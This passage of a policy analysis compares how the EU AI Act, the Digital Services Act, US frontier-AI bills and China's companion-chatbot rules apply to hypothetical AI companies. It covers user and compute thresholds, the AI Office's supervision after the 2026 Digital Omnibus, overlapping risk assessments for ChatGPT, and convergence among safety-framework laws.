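| Open-weight developer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Search chatbot company | Yes, once designated, but doubtful for chats without search | No | No | No |
| Large laboratory | Yes, once designated, but doubtful for chats without search | Yes | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

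The companion app falls outside all four laws, although it has 30 times the number of monthly users that triggers a safety assessment in China. The AI Act does require it to tell people they are talking to a machine. The company that developed its model may also have duties, but they cover the model rather than the app's use of it as a companion.

The two US laws deal best with the staff-only laboratory. Both require it to publish a safety framework and send regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would also bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. The government would publish a list of the developers that had filed, so outsiders could see whom the law covers, which they still can't do for the AI Act's most capable models.

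The AI Act may not cover this laboratory, because its model rules apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, and a company that keeps a model to itself arguably hasn't done so. However, the Commission's guidance does not extend the exemption for internal use to models with systemic risk. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, observes that a model's developer can create systemic risks even with few customers. That supports coverage in principle, although a developer with no customers is in a different legal position.

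Only the EU covers the open-weight developer. The company spends enough to be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and only the compute test excludes it. The Secretary of Commerce also could not use the bill's emergency powers to suspend the developer's model, however dangerous it proved to be, because the compute test keeps the model from counting as a frontier model.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell into the same gap, between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. On those figures, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as California's. The ratio is uncertain because outside estimates of training compute have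 proved unreliable for Anthropic's models.

The search chatbot company is in the opposite position. It has strict duties only because of the size of its audience, and it must assess a service built on a model that it didn't train. It may have to bargain with the model's developer for information about training data or known weaknesses.

Legislators could replace the four laws with one that used two thresholds, 45 million EU users and 10^26 operations. A law that required meeting either threshold would cover the staff-only laboratory, the search chatbot company and the large laboratory, while one that required meeting both would cover only the large laboratory. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would add the open-weight developer to the first version and nobody to the second. The companion app would remain exempt in every version. Legislators would need a much lower user threshold for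 companion services to include it, with duties that a company earning $30 million a year could afford.

### One company under two EU regimes

OpenAI, for example, has duties under the Digital Services Act because of ChatGPT's reach, and probably has duties under the AI Act because of the compute used to train its leading models. The AI Act's drafters expected that both laws could apply to the same service. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points to Recital 119, which describes a search engine provided through a chatbot that searches "in principle, all websites" and combines what it finds into one answer.

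#### Who supervises

The AI Act originally gave the Commission's AI Office a role in supervising AI products whose maker had also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervised most other AI products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division. Legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August.

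The AI Office is now the only authority that enforces the AI Act against two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions to this group include critical infrastructure, the courts and products such as medical devices. The second group is systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, whoever developed the model.

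ChatGPT belongs to both groups, so its designation changed little about who enforces the AI Act against it. Designation matters more for a service like the invented search chatbot, which runs on another firm's model. National authorities would supervise it under the AI Act until the Commission designated it, and then the AI Office would take over. The companion app would stay with national authorities. The threshold of 45 million users therefore now helps determine who enforces the AI Act, as well as who has strict duties under the Digital Services Act.

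This arrangement lets one institution look at the service, the product and the model together, but a busy AI Office might neglect a problem that a national authority would have pursued. The Omnibus partly guards against this by letting a national authority that suspects a violation ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

A recital in the European Union regulation allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, even though the same institution supervises both. Suppose an audit of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act found that the chatbot readily gave instructions for a cyberattack. Without OpenAI's consent, the AI Office could not rely on the audit and would have to request the evidence again under its own powers. The restriction protects companies from handing over documents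 for one purpose and being penalized for another, but it reduces the benefit of having a single supervisor.

The same recital addresses double punishment. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for violations of its rules on general-purpose models, in addition to any fine under the Digital Services Act. Authorities must take into account any final fine for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. They can still fine a company under both laws for different conduct.

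#### Who assesses which risk

The Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for AI systems inside a designated service. The company carries out its yearly risk assessment, mitigation and audit under that Act. The Commission's platform staff review the results and may ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still investigate violations of the AI Act afterward.

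An older recital, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 118*, covers models as well as products. A model embedded in a designated service is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules, and the company's corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover "emerge and are identified".

Palumbo takes this as evidence that systemic risk means much the same thing in both laws. The Digital Services Act's list of protected interests is open-ended, and the AI Act's list ends with society as a whole, which could include almost anything. The main difference is that risks under the Digital Services Act come from a service's large audience, while those under the AI Act can come from a model's capabilities as well as its reach.

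The two triggers can address some of the same risks. Lorente and Gardhouse apply the Digital Services Act's risk categories to ChatGPT and find that they cover several dangers usually associated with powerful models. They count instructions for building weapons or committing fraud as a risk of illegal activity, and help with designing biological threats as a risk to public security. An assessment of ChatGPT would be incomplete without these dangers.

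But one assessment can't entirely replace the other. A review of ChatGPT as a service in the EU wouldn't normally examine whether thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, or what happens when a business customer builds an autonomous agent on the same model. If OpenAI could rely on the presumption for those risks too, the user threshold would weaken the capability-based duties. The presumption is best read as covering only the model's use within the designated service. It also appears in a recital rather than in the articles that impose the duties, so a court would treat it as guidance.

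OpenAI can't make much use of the presumption yet, because the AI Office can already enforce the model duties but the company's first assessment under the Digital Services Act isn't due until January.

#### A harm that can fall between the two

Separate duties can leave a gap, as the example of emotional dependence on chatbots shows. The Digital Services Act's strict duties may apply only to ChatGPT's search function. The Commission has made this kind of distinction before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service. Under the AI Act, OpenAI could argue that dependence isn't a systemic risk because much weaker chatbots also cause it. If both interpretations prevailed, neither law would require OpenAI to assess the harm, even though the company meets both thresholds many times over.

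Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, sees the designation as a response to an existing gap in EU law. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, he argues that no EU rule previously required companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks in the chatbot application itself. The Commission could now require OpenAI to build in safeguards for users' well-being, such as an emergency mechanism for someone in immediate danger. Bassini leaves open whether the duties extend beyond search. If they don't, such a mechanism would achieve little, because a person in crisis may be talking to the chatbot rather than searching for information.

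Lorente and Gardhouse would close the gap by counting all ChatGPT users toward the threshold, since the chatbot runs searches automatically, and they cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of prompts. They also argue that custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users build and share publicly, make ChatGPT partly an online platform. The platform argument is more useful for protecting teenagers, because it could bring in the Act's specific duty to protect minors. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so it isn't clear that this part of the service would reach 45 million users. The 46% estimate can also be used to argue against counting all users, since it implies that more than half of prompts involve no search. It would be clearer for the Commission to specify that the chat function is a related system of the search engine.

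### Are countries converging on rules for models?

Combining the two triggers would be simpler internationally if countries agreed on what model developers must do and kept their own rules for products. A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 provides evidence on agreement about developers' duties. It covers nine frameworks: six state laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts; the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice; commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul; and a proposal from Anthropic.

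All nine require a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all also require protection against theft or unauthorized access. A large developer can therefore reuse much of its work across jurisdictions.

The agreement means less than nine independent endorsements would, because the frameworks influenced one another. New York and Massachusetts moved toward SB 53's text, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to inform legislators. Some people also worked on several of the documents. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write both the California report and part of the EU's Code. CSIS describes the result as coevolution rather than other governments copying Europe. It also treats the shared measures as a minimum that the parties could accept, not as proof that they are enough.

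Legislators have mostly abandoned stricter proposals. None of the newer state bills contains SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and New York removed a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. Legislators still disagree about outside evaluation. Illinois requires audits, while California only requires companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The EU's Code requires outside evaluation but makes exceptions, for instance if a developer can't find suitable experts.

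The frameworks also differ in which developers and risks they cover, and the EU includes more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do. All of these laws require much the same kind of safety framework from the developers they cover, but only the EU would require the open-weight developer in the example to write one.

CSIS's comparison can't show whether rules on deployment are diverging, because all nine frameworks it covers are about developing models. It leaves out the Digital Services Act, China's companion rules and California's labeling law. Those laws impose very different duties, but they also regulate different products, so the differences are weak evidence of divergence. Comparing the rules for companion chatbots would be fairer. China has dedicated rules for them, the EU's strict duties don't cover chatbots that are neither platforms nor search engines, and US states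 have passed chatbot laws that differ widely.

Rules for companion apps, at least, vary far more between jurisdictions than rules for frontier models do. These differences mainly burden smaller companies. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue can adapt one safety framework for several governments, while a companion app company with $30 million may need a different product in each jurisdiction.
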